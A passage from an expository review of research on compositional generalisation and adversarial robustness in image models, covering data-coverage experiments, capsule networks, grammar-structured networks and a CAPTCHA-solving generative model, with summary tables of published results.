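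The models learned the lowest rules first. The number of examples needed to satisfy the rules at level $\ell$ grew as $m^{\ell+1}$, so each further level required $m$ times as many. Cagnetta's classifiers, by contrast, learned all levels at about the same training-set size. The difference makes sense if both kinds of network learn from correlations, because a symbol correlates strongly with its immediate neighbours but only weakly with distant parts of the string, and weak correlations take more data to detect. A diffusion model trained on an intermediate number of strings therefore produces groups of symbols that are correct locally but don't fit together.

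Favero and colleagues saw a similar order in a model trained on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. It first produced textures, then vague regions of colour. After about a million training images it produced object-like parts without a consistent whole, and later coherent scenes. When they compared generated and real pictures using the layers of a trained classifier, the statistics of the early layers, which respond to local features, matched first. This order fits the theory but does not prove that the model had learned a grammar, because nobody knows the rules behind photographs.

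The middle stage resembles the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues found because both combine plausible features in impossible arrangements. Perhaps global arrangement takes the most data to learn. That would be a more hopeful diagnosis than Goertzel's, but it is speculative because the classifiers trained on strings did not learn in stages.

### Seeing some combinations and predicting the rest

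Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied separable attributes instead of parts. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, each picture shows one object with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has $n$ possible values, which makes a grid of $n^2$ combinations. The training set contains $k$ combinations for every value, $nk$ in total, and the test set contains the remaining $n(n-k)$. With $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, for example, the network is trained on eight combinations and tested on the other eight. Unlabelled properties such as position vary freely.

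In their main experiments, Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on five collections of simple or computer-generated pictures. They deliberately favored the network, including by choosing the version that did best on the test combinations, which nobody could do in practice.

With three values per attribute and two of the three combinations seen for each value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, it fell sharply for some attributes and hardly at all for others. It dropped by about 78 points for recognising coloured digits, but by only 3 for recognising orientation in one set of abstract shapes. Performance improved when the researchers added attribute values while showing all but one combination for each, and when they kept the number of values fixed but showed more combinations.

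Quadrupling the training set with more pictures of the same combinations did not help, leaving a drop of 60 to 80 points on unseen combinations. But this comparison used $k = 1$, where each colour appears with only one shape. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a network can get both labels right by looking only at colour, and training on more red circles will not correct this. The failure was therefore close to unavoidable. The result shows that quantity cannot replace variety, but it is a weaker test of whether quantity helps once the combinations have some variety.

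As coverage of the grid grew, the networks' internal states went through three phases:

| Share of combinations seen | Attributes readable from the features | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Less than 80% correct | Near chance | Entangled |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% correct | 60% to 80% | Partly additive |
| Above 75% | About 100% correct | Above 90% on most datasets | Strongly additive |

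"Additive" means linearly factorized. In the last phase, sums of one vector per attribute value explained more than 80% of the variation in the features, and the directions for the two attributes were nearly perpendicular. In the middle phase, a linear decoder could read both attributes almost perfectly, yet the network's own answers were wrong on 20% to 40% of new combinations. Decoder accuracy alone could therefore mislead anyone testing Goertzel's Proposition 2. The decoder had an advantage because its training data covered the whole grid.

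### Why two combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also proved that when the features are exactly additive, $k = 2$ combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on all unseen combinations. The proof also assumes that the $2n$ attribute vectors span $2n-1$ dimensions, so that they don't duplicate one another.

A three-by-three grid shows why. Suppose training includes red circles and squares, blue squares and triangles, and green triangles and circles. Each value occurs in two combinations. The network has never seen a blue circle, but its vector follows from three that it has seen:

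$$z(\text{blue, circle}) = z(\text{blue, square}) - z(\text{red, square}) + z(\text{red, circle})$$

Subtracting the red square from the blue square leaves the difference between blue and red, and adding this difference to the red circle turns it blue. Similar sums give the red triangle and the green square. In a larger grid, the seen combinations must also be connected. Suppose two colours occur only with two of the shapes, and two other colours only with two other shapes. Each colour and shape still appears in two combinations, but no chain of additions and subtractions leads from one group to the other.

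The theorem assumes that the network already has additive features. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only after seeing more than three quarters of the grid, when little of it was left to predict. The saving therefore applies mainly to networks that acquired their features elsewhere.

Uselis and colleagues tested two families of large pretrained networks. DINO models learn from pictures without labels, and CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. They estimated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, and used these vectors to classify the other combinations. On each dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and the newer DINO model did best on shape, size and orientation. No model was perfect, so their features are only partly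 additive.

A second test trained a small nonlinear classifier on the frozen features. All the pretrained models did better than the network trained from scratch, and all still improved as the classifier was trained on more combinations. These tests are also somewhat lenient, because CLIP's pretraining data may well have included the held-out combinations, such as red circles and blue squares.

### When scaling works

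*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that more data does not help. The trained networks received a list of numbers and a description of a task, and had to compute the task's result. Each task combined $K$ out of $M$ modules. In the main experiments, each module was a table of weights, and a weighted sum of $K$ tables defined a small network whose outputs the trained network had to reproduce. The trained networks were plain, fully connected networks with no special provision for modules.

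Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of possible tasks grew, even when training left out 99% of them or more. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, given enough tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every combination of modules with a number of units that grows in proportion to $M$, whereas memorising the tasks would require exponentially many units. They did not establish whether training is guaranteed to find the compact solution.

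The two papers disagree mostly because they use the word "data" differently. Redhardt and colleagues scaled the data by adding new combinations, whereas Uselis and colleagues scaled its quantity by adding pictures of old combinations. Uselis and colleagues also found that new combinations helped, so the two papers agree that covering more combinations matters more than adding more pictures.

One paper reports success after training on 1% of combinations and the other required over 75%, but these percentages are hard to compare. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules out of 32, so a training set with only 1% of them still contains each module in about 1,700 different tasks. In a ten-by-ten grid of colours and shapes, training on 20% of the combinations shows each colour with only two shapes, which makes a colour much harder to isolate than a module. Redhardt and colleagues also gave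 their networks a description of the task, while an image classifier has to find the attributes in the pixels.

Redhardt and colleagues clarified what coverage means by restricting the training tasks. Generalisation failed when they left out a module altogether, and also when they split the modules into groups that never occurred together, which is the problem of unlinked blocks in the colour-shape grid. It also suffered when they made a few modules unusually rare, but not when they made a few unusually common. Photographs probably have the same weakness, because many objects and attributes are rare in any collection. Nobody can check these conditions directly in real data, because nobody knows the full list of modules.

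The form of the task description mattered surprisingly little. In the hardest version, the network got only examples of the task's inputs and outputs. A linear decoder could not recover the modules from this description, but it recovered them well from the network's third hidden layer ($R^2 = 0.90$, where 1 is perfect), and the network scored 0.97 on new tasks. In the easiest version, the description listed the modules outright, but networks that failed to generalise lost this separation in their deeper layers, much as the networks of Liang and colleagues mixed up two coordinates that they had received separately.

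Decodability tracked success closely in these experiments, but in the colour-shape grid it appeared well before success did. The choice of decoder may explain the difference. Redhardt and colleagues scored their decoder on held-out tasks, so it had to generalise to new combinations. This is a stricter test of structure than scoring a decoder trained on every combination, and a better test of Proposition 2.

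The relation also held, though less closely, for four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues gave them prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on types of prompt whose components a decoder could recover from their internal states, and decodability explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success. These correlations do not show that the decodable states caused the success, since easy prompts might produce both.

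It is less clear whether larger networks help. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, tested the suggestion of Redhardt and colleagues and found no significant gain on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with 100,000 training samples in each setting. Larger models may help only after the training data cover enough combinations, but the experiment did not vary coverage and model size together.

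Improvement can also look more sudden than it is. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) trained diffusion models on synthetic pictures and asked for combinations absent from the training set. Success on a combination depended on the product of several abilities. If a model gets each of three attributes right half the time, independently, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% per attribute, it gets all three right about 73% of the time.

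### Combining events in video

Simulated videos allow the same experiment with events instead of still objects. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models to continue videos of simple shapes that moved, fell or collided according to the laws of mechanics. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the rest of the video.

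For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, predicted the speed with an average error of 0.012. The tool that measured speeds in the videos had an error of 0.010 alone, so the model's error was close to the smallest that could be detected. When the ball was faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training, the error was 0.427. Neither more videos nor larger models reduced such errors. The models could fill even large gaps within the range they had seen, but a rule such as "the ball keeps its speed" should also work outside that range.

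New combinations went better. In a second simulation, each video contained a red ball and four out of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which gives 70 possible sets. Kang and colleagues kept ten sets for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically plausible. The project's website, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, gives the share of implausible videos:

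| Model | Sets seen in training | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Largest | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Largest | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | Not listed | 24% |

The large improvement from 67% to 10% fits the finding that coverage matters. However, it does not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the number of distinct videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of sets. The smaller model's result supports Redhardt and colleagues on the value of model size.

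The models failed at some much simpler combinations. In one test, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares, moving at constant speed. Given the first frames of a video with a blue ball, the model turned the ball into a square. Ambiguous training data could explain the errors of the classifiers trained on one shape per colour, but not this error, because shapes stayed the same throughout every training video. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the most similar training video instead of learning a rule. The models gave most weight to colour when matching videos, followed by size, speed and shape.

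Yet the models could combine whole events. In some training videos a blue square slid while a red ball stayed still, and in others the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. The trained model correctly continued a video in which both moved. It also handled a collision followed by a bounce off the wall, though it had only seen each separately. An event grammar would represent both cases as familiar parts in a new arrangement. One possible reason for the difference is that two objects occupy different regions of the picture, so a model can treat them separately, whereas the colour and shape of one ball occupy the same pixels and have to be disentangled.

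These models had at most 456 million parameters and learned only from the simulations. Their failures show what this kind of training can leave unlearned, but they don't indicate what much larger video models can do.

### Attacking classifiers that learned from generated data

Goertzel's Proposition 1 predicts that networks trained on pictures from an image grammar would still be brittle and still accept fooling images. Two groups have trained classifiers on generated data and then attacked them, but neither group used a grammar to generate the data.

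*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses data generated by a very simple rule. A point in 500 dimensions belongs to one category if its distance from the origin is 1 and to the other if it is 1.3. After training on 50 million such points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

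Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless found errors by searching along the spheres, so that every altered point still belonged to its original category beyond dispute. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network was not especially bad, either. By their theorem, a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

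$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A classifier that is wrong on one point in 10 million could therefore reach only about 0.23.

A second network in the same paper bears more directly on Goertzel's remedy, because its form matched the rule. It squares its hidden activations, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

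$$\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, it was. With a million points it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its coefficients were wrong. On a typical point the mistakes cancel out, and an attacker only has to move the point along one of the bad directions.

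Gilmer and colleagues then started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss improved, but within 1,000 steps attacks succeeded again. So a network with the right structure can still be brittle if it is trained only to improve average performance. In a network structured as a grammar, such training could likewise set the strengths of part detectors and relations badly.

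These results don't make brittleness inevitable, even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses distances between points to produce a robust classifier for them. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so points on the inner sphere are generally closer to one another than points on the outer sphere are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the bound alone is unlikely to account for practical adversarial examples.

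Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used images closer to pictures of everyday objects. A graphics program rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional models in 11 categories, with camera position and lighting chosen at random. All objects had the same surface material and background, so a classifier could not use either as a shortcut. After training, the researchers looked for small changes in the camera or lighting that made a correct answer wrong. These changes add no noise, and the program could have produced every altered picture for the training set.

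| Network | Accuracy | Camera attack succeeds | Lighting attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the successful camera attacks moved the camera by only 1.83% of its range on average. Removing shortcuts and misleading labels from the data did not eliminate the brittleness, as expected from Proposition 1. But these classifiers were not very accurate, and the attacks succeeded most often on the least accurate ones. When a network gets a quarter of all pictures wrong, it is not surprising that many correct answers lie close to an error. The result would be stronger evidence of brittleness if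 the network were right 99% of the time.

Madan and colleagues tested highly accurate networks on much simpler data. Every coordinate of a point lay between −10 and 10 in one category and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate identifies the category. It was still easy to find points within those ranges that networks with over 99% accuracy misclassified. Enough training data made the networks robust, as Yuille and Liu's argument about finite datasets would suggest, but the amount needed grew steeply with the number of dimensions. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many points, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of these misclassified points to a training set of 100,000 did not help.

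Robustness also depended on a network's random starting weights. At a training-set size where one network had become robust, retraining it on newly sampled points left it robust, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time. Retraining it from different starting weights raised the attack success rate to 99%. A test of Proposition 1 should therefore use many networks for each grammar, because a single network could be robust or brittle only because of its starting weights.

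None of these studies tests Proposition 1 directly. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on data generated by a grammar and measured their errors and their sensitivity to synonyms, but not their resistance to attack. Gilmer, Madan and their colleagues attacked networks, but their data had no production rules with alternative parts. Their attacks always started from a correctly labelled example, so they provide no evidence about fooling images.

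Combining the two approaches would not be difficult. The Random Hierarchy Model encodes each input symbol as a short list of numbers, with a 1 in the position for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. If an attacker changes each number by less than 0.5, the largest number still marks the right symbol, so the true class cannot have changed. A parser that first picks out the largest number in each list would be immune to such an attack. Attacking the trained networks in the same way would show how much of this immunity they gain by recovering the grammar.

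## Classifiers built from parts, capsules and grammars

Several groups have built a decomposition into a classifier, rather than relying on training to produce one, and then tested the classifier on distorted, occluded or adversarially attacked images. These tests come closer to Goertzel's remedy than the experiments on generated data do, but only if the trained network actually decomposes the image and the attack is strong, and both conditions often fail.

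### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks tried, so it can overstate a network's robustness but never understate it. If an attack fools a network on 30% of pictures, at least 30% have an adversarial perturbation within the limit, and a better search might find more. A low success rate can mean that such perturbations are rare or that the search missed them. To tell which, a tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

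Most attacks follow the gradient, so anything that flattens the gradient can make them stall. Suppose a network computes an internal score $s$ for the correct category but reports

$$q = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The slope of $q$ is $2s/(1+s^2)^2$. At $s = 1$ this is 0.5, but at $s = 10$ it is about 0.002, so the reported score hardly reacts to small changes in a confidently classified picture. The network looks robust to an attacker who watches only $q$.

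An attacker who knows the formula for $q$, which comes from capsule networks, can undo it. Since $q/(1-q) = s^2$, the quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ equals $\ln s$, which has a slope of 0.1 at $s = 10$, about fifty times that of $q$. This conversion gives the attacker a steeper slope to follow but leaves the network exactly as easy to fool as before. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) used this conversion to attack capsule networks.

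### How capsules vote

A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs together form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation. The design is therefore meant to capture both kinds of compositional representation, parts of a whole and separable attributes. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) built the first network of this kind that learned which parts belong to which whole. They intended the active capsules to form the nodes of a parse tree, with each capsule assigned to a parent in the layer above.

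Capsule $i$, with output $u_i$, first predicts the output of every possible parent $j$ by multiplying $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$. An eye capsule, for example, can predict where the face should be and how it should be tilted. Each parent then forms a weighted sum of these votes and squashes it to a length below 1:

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

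The weights $c_{ij}$ come from a softmax over numbers $b_{ij}$, which start out equal. After each round, the network raises $b_{ij}$ by the agreement between the vote and the parent's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + v_j \cdot \hat u_{j|i}$$

In an invented example, two parts, an eye and a mouth, have two possible parents, a face and a house. Both parts vote $(1, 0)$ for the face, so their votes agree. For the house, one part votes $(1, 0)$ and the other votes $(-1, 0)$, so their votes cancel.

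| Round | Weight of each part on "face" | Length of face capsule | Length of house capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the votes of several parts agree on a whole, that whole is strengthened and the parts' votes for other wholes gradually weaken. If this worked as intended, it would help against fooling images, because forty scattered eyes would produce forty conflicting votes for the face's position. It offers less protection against small perturbations, since an attacker who alters $u_i$ alters all the votes that depend on it.

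The first capsule network was shallow, with 1,152 low-level capsules and ten top-level ones, one per digit, so routing happened only between these two layers. Training used a margin loss, which penalised the correct digit's capsule if its output vector was shorter than 0.9 and the other digits' capsules if theirs were longer than 0.1. A second network reconstructed the image from the correct digit's capsule, and reconstruction errors added to the loss.

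The capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many weights. On pairs of digits printed almost on top of each other, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained both networks on digits that were only shifted, then tested them on digits that were rotated, sheared, stretched or shifted. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although they did equally well on ordinary digits.

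### Pooling did better than routing

The convolutional network in the last test was a weak rival. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) replaced that rival's fully connected layers with average pooling, which averages each filter's activations over the whole picture and was already standard in image classification. The resulting network classified 94.11% of the transformed digits correctly, 15 percentage points more than the capsule network, and had 5.3 million weights compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million.

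Average pooling discards where in the picture each feature occurred, so the network that coped best with transformed digits had less explicit information about the arrangement of parts than the capsule network. A network can recognise a tilted 7 without that information, but a grammar needs it to reject a face with its features in the wrong places.

Gu and colleagues also changed the capsule network one component at a time. They started from a simplified version that had no routing and used the same matrices at every position, which scored 93.55% on the transformed digits:

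| Change to the simplified capsule network | Accuracy on transformed digits |
|---|---|
| None | 93.55% |
| Routing restored | 90.07% |
| Separate matrices for each position | 80.49% |
| Squashing removed | 80.42% |
| Reconstruction removed | 93.49% |
| Reconstruction from all capsules, not only the correct one | 95.09% |
| Margin loss replaced by the usual cross-entropy loss | 94.67% |

Routing, which was supposed to build the parse tree, made the network worse. Sharing the matrices helped a lot, and Gu and colleagues explain that this amounts to average pooling.

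They attribute the capsule network's original 13-point advantage to its larger filters, which covered 9 by 9 pixels instead of 5 by 5. Filter size did matter, since the convolutional network led by three points when both networks used 3-by-3 filters. But the capsule network still led by nine points when both used 7-by-7 filters, so filter size does not explain the whole advantage.

The overlapping digits provide better evidence for routing. Gu and colleagues credit the capsule network's success there mainly to the extra capacity of its many matrices. But Sabour and colleagues had already found that the error fell from 7.5% with one round of routing to 5.2% with three. Extra rounds add no weights, so capacity cannot explain that difference. Routing may well help decide which strokes belong to which digit, a form of binding, even though it does nothing for tilted digits.

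### No parse tree

Whether capsule networks decompose pictures at all is a separate question. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, examined 121 architectures, including much deeper ones than the original. In a working parse tree, a capsule for a curved stroke would send its output to "loop" in one picture and to "hook" in another. They therefore measured how much each capsule's routing weights varied from picture to picture, as a share of the variation under perfect routing. A capsule with perfect routing always picks exactly one parent and uses all $n$ parents equally often, so each weight has a standard deviation of

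$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

From this share they calculated how many parents a capsule effectively chose between. In a typical five-layer network, the number was below two for the second and third layers, so a capsule's parent was mostly the same whatever the picture showed. Only the last stage, where the labels directly influence training, had noticeably more variety.

Many capsules also stopped working altogether. In the fourth layer, 63% were permanently inactive, and in other networks this rose to 84%. The equations explain why. The gradient for a capsule's matrices is proportional to the capsule's own activity, and the gradient for its activity is proportional to the matrices:

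$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \propto u_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} \propto W_{ij}$$

Once both are close to zero, neither can grow again. On average, fewer than six capsules in the fourth layer were still alive, although the network had to distinguish ten digits. At the bottom of the hierarchy, every capsule was active for every picture, even though a capsule that stands for a part should be inactive when that part is missing.

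Rotating or shifting a picture should change only the direction of a capsule's vector, but it also changed the length, and larger transformations changed it more. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that no parse tree emerges. They studied the original routing method and expect similar problems in other versions that use a softmax. The best capsule network they cite reached 60.07% on ImageNet, while the best transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90%.

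If a capsule network has no readable decomposition, its performance under attack neither supports nor refutes Goertzel's remedy.

### Conflicting results under attack

Michels and colleagues compared capsule and convolutional networks that were equally accurate on ordinary pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They tested the networks with four attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to a picture that produces a wrong label chosen in advance, while DeepFool searches for one that produces any wrong label. The boundary attack, which needs no gradient, starts from heavy noise that the network already misclassifies and moves step by step towards the original picture while keeping the label wrong. The universal attack searches for a single change that works on many pictures.

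The average length of the changes, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second, was:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
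| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The capsule network looks nearly twice as robust as the other network on three of the datasets under DeepFool, but it is easier to fool on three under the boundary attack. Michels and colleagues conclude that neither design is generally more robust.

The table also suggests that DeepFool works badly on capsule networks. DeepFool seeks any wrong label, while the Carlini–Wagner attack seeks a particular one, so the smallest change DeepFool needs cannot be larger. On the convolutional networks, DeepFool's changes were always smaller, as expected. On the capsule networks they were larger for three of the four datasets, so DeepFool must have missed many smaller perturbations. At least part of the capsule networks' apparent advantage therefore comes from the attack's failure to find them.

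A later comparison, *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable to capsules. It tested DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, against ResNet20, a standard convolutional network, on datasets that included GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The attack was projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$.

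| Dataset | Limit $\epsilon$ | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the advantage of capsules appears only on more complex images. Michels and colleagues had found the reverse: their capsule networks did comparatively well on MNIST and badly on CIFAR-10. The disagreement may have several causes, since the two groups used different capsule networks, comparison models and attacks. Given these conflicting results, we cannot simply say that capsules resist attack.

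RobCaps includes a control, a convolutional network with the same layout as DeepCaps but without capsules. It was less robust than DeepCaps on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 at every strength. But the two networks also differed in their loss functions, and only DeepCaps had to reconstruct its input. The loss could matter a lot, because the margin loss and its gradient are both exactly zero when the correct capsule is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1. An attack that tried to increase this loss would have no direction to follow on the pictures that the network classifies most confidently. That cannot have happened everywhere, given how thoroughly the attack defeated DeepCaps on MNIST, but it could account for some of the surviving 37%.

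The same paper used the Carlini–Wagner attack with at most ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack fooled DeepCaps on 86.8% of the digits and both convolutional networks on all of them. Because the attack had so few steps, the remaining 13.2% may only show that DeepCaps takes longer to fool. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled every network every time, though it took an average change of 0.34 to fool DeepCaps and only 0.12 to fool ResNet20.

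Routing, the assignment of parts to wholes, seems to have contributed little to this robustness. When Marchisio and colleagues cut routing to a single round, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded less often on MNIST (74.0%) and needed larger changes on CIFAR-10 (0.46). The results were less clear under projected gradient descent, where routing helped slightly on MNIST and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell faster without it, but they still conclude that routing adds little.

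Reconstruction may also help detect adversarial images. If an attacker alters a 4 so that the network classifies it as a 9, the reconstruction should resemble a 9, and a large mismatch with the input can reveal the attack. Gu and colleagues cite work showing that this method detects adversarial images, but they also cite an attack designed specifically for capsule networks, which lowered the networks' accuracy and evaded detection more often. They left adversarial perturbations out of their own experiments because, in their view, the race between attacks and defences makes it difficult to reach a firm conclusion about capsules.

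### A grammar for the wiring

In AOGNets, the grammar describes the network instead of the picture. Li and colleagues divide a layer's output into groups of filters, for example four, and treat them as a sentence of four words. A block of the network then contains a node for every run of neighbouring words. An And-node joins the outputs for a left part and a right part, and an Or-node combines the different ways to split the sentence. With four words, the full block has ten And-nodes, ten Or-nodes and ten terminal nodes, which take the words directly as input. They prune this to 21 nodes by removing mirror images.

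This is an And-Or graph in form, but its words are groups of filters, each of which covers the whole picture, and none has to correspond to a part such as an eye or a wheel. The Or-nodes also add up all their alternatives instead of selecting one, so the block never produces a single parse. The design does not guarantee the readable decomposition that Goertzel had in mind.

The networks were nevertheless accurate, and somewhat harder to fool. Li and colleagues attacked them with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues at two strengths:

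| Network | Weights | Clean images | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 78.31% | 16.3% | 0.85% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 million | 77.65% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| AOGNet, small | 12.0 million | 77.72% | 18.1% | 1.4% |
| AOGNet, medium | 40.3 million | 80.18% | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| AOGNet, large | 60.1 million | 80.66% | 30.2% | 2.6% |

The large AOGNet still classified nearly twice as many images correctly as ResNet-152 at the lower strength. Comparing the small AOGNet with DenseNet-161 is more informative because they are equally accurate on clean images. The small AOGNet leads by five points at the lower strength and trails slightly at the higher one. Most of the large AOGNet's advantage came with greater size and accuracy.

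A single-step attack is also a weak test. It relies on the network being nearly linear along that step, so a more strongly curved network can withstand one step and still fail against several smaller ones. Li and colleagues call the experiment simple and leave other attacks to future work. They also found that AOGNets had more filters that matched a recognisable concept than the other networks they compared. The more readable network was therefore also more robust to this attack, as expected from Proposition 2, but the evidence comes from a few networks in one family.

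### Letters made of outlines

The Recursive Cortical Network is much closer to an image grammar in the original sense. The company Vicarious developed it and tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that Yuille and Liu cited as a success for compositional models. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains how it works.

The network represents shape and appearance as separate attributes. It models outlines as a hierarchy, in which letters are made of curves and curves of short edges. A second model fills in the surfaces, on the assumption that neighbouring patches look alike unless an outline separates them. The network can therefore recognise an "A" filled with a pattern it has never seen, much as a person can recognise a rainbow-coloured banana.

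Each piece of an outline can shift a little, so that the network tolerates different handwriting. Sideways links, like the relations in Zhu and Mumford's grammar, make neighbouring pieces move together. Without them, every piece would shift independently and the letter would lose its shape.

To read a string, the network first collects evidence from the bottom up. In the word "under", the "u" running into the "n" can look like an "m" when seen in isolation. The network considers both readings, and a top-down pass picks the one that best explains all the strokes. This rules out the "m", even if the evidence for it was strong at first.

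Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Websites consider a CAPTCHA useless if programs can solve 1% of its puzzles. People solve 87.4% of the reCAPTCHA puzzles, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017). *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that the model also outperformed deep networks at reading text in photographs, while using 300 times less training data than they did.

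An article linked by GI-Radar, a German computing newsletter, says that an ordinary neural network reached 89.9% accuracy after training on 2.3 million CAPTCHAs, but did far worse when the letters stood slightly further apart. The Recursive Cortical Network kept its accuracy because it had learned the letters individually, so wider spacing only rearranged familiar parts.

The benefit here plausibly comes from decomposition, though not necessarily from the whole hierarchy. An ordinary classifier that cut the string into letters and classified them one at a time should be insensitive to spacing too. Vicarious also built a good deal of knowledge about outlines and surfaces into its model.

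George and colleagues note that a convolutional network can learn to classify QR codes, or even patterns of noise, that people find hard to tell apart. A model restricted to outlines and smooth surfaces should have trouble using faint, noise-like patterns, which are the features that Ilyas and colleagues blame for brittleness. If so, the model's particular building blocks would protect it, rather than the mere fact that it is built from parts. But success with visible changes such as spacing, clutter and unusual fonts does not establish that the model's lowest-level edge detectors can withstand small adversarial perturbations.

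### Learning to ignore a patch

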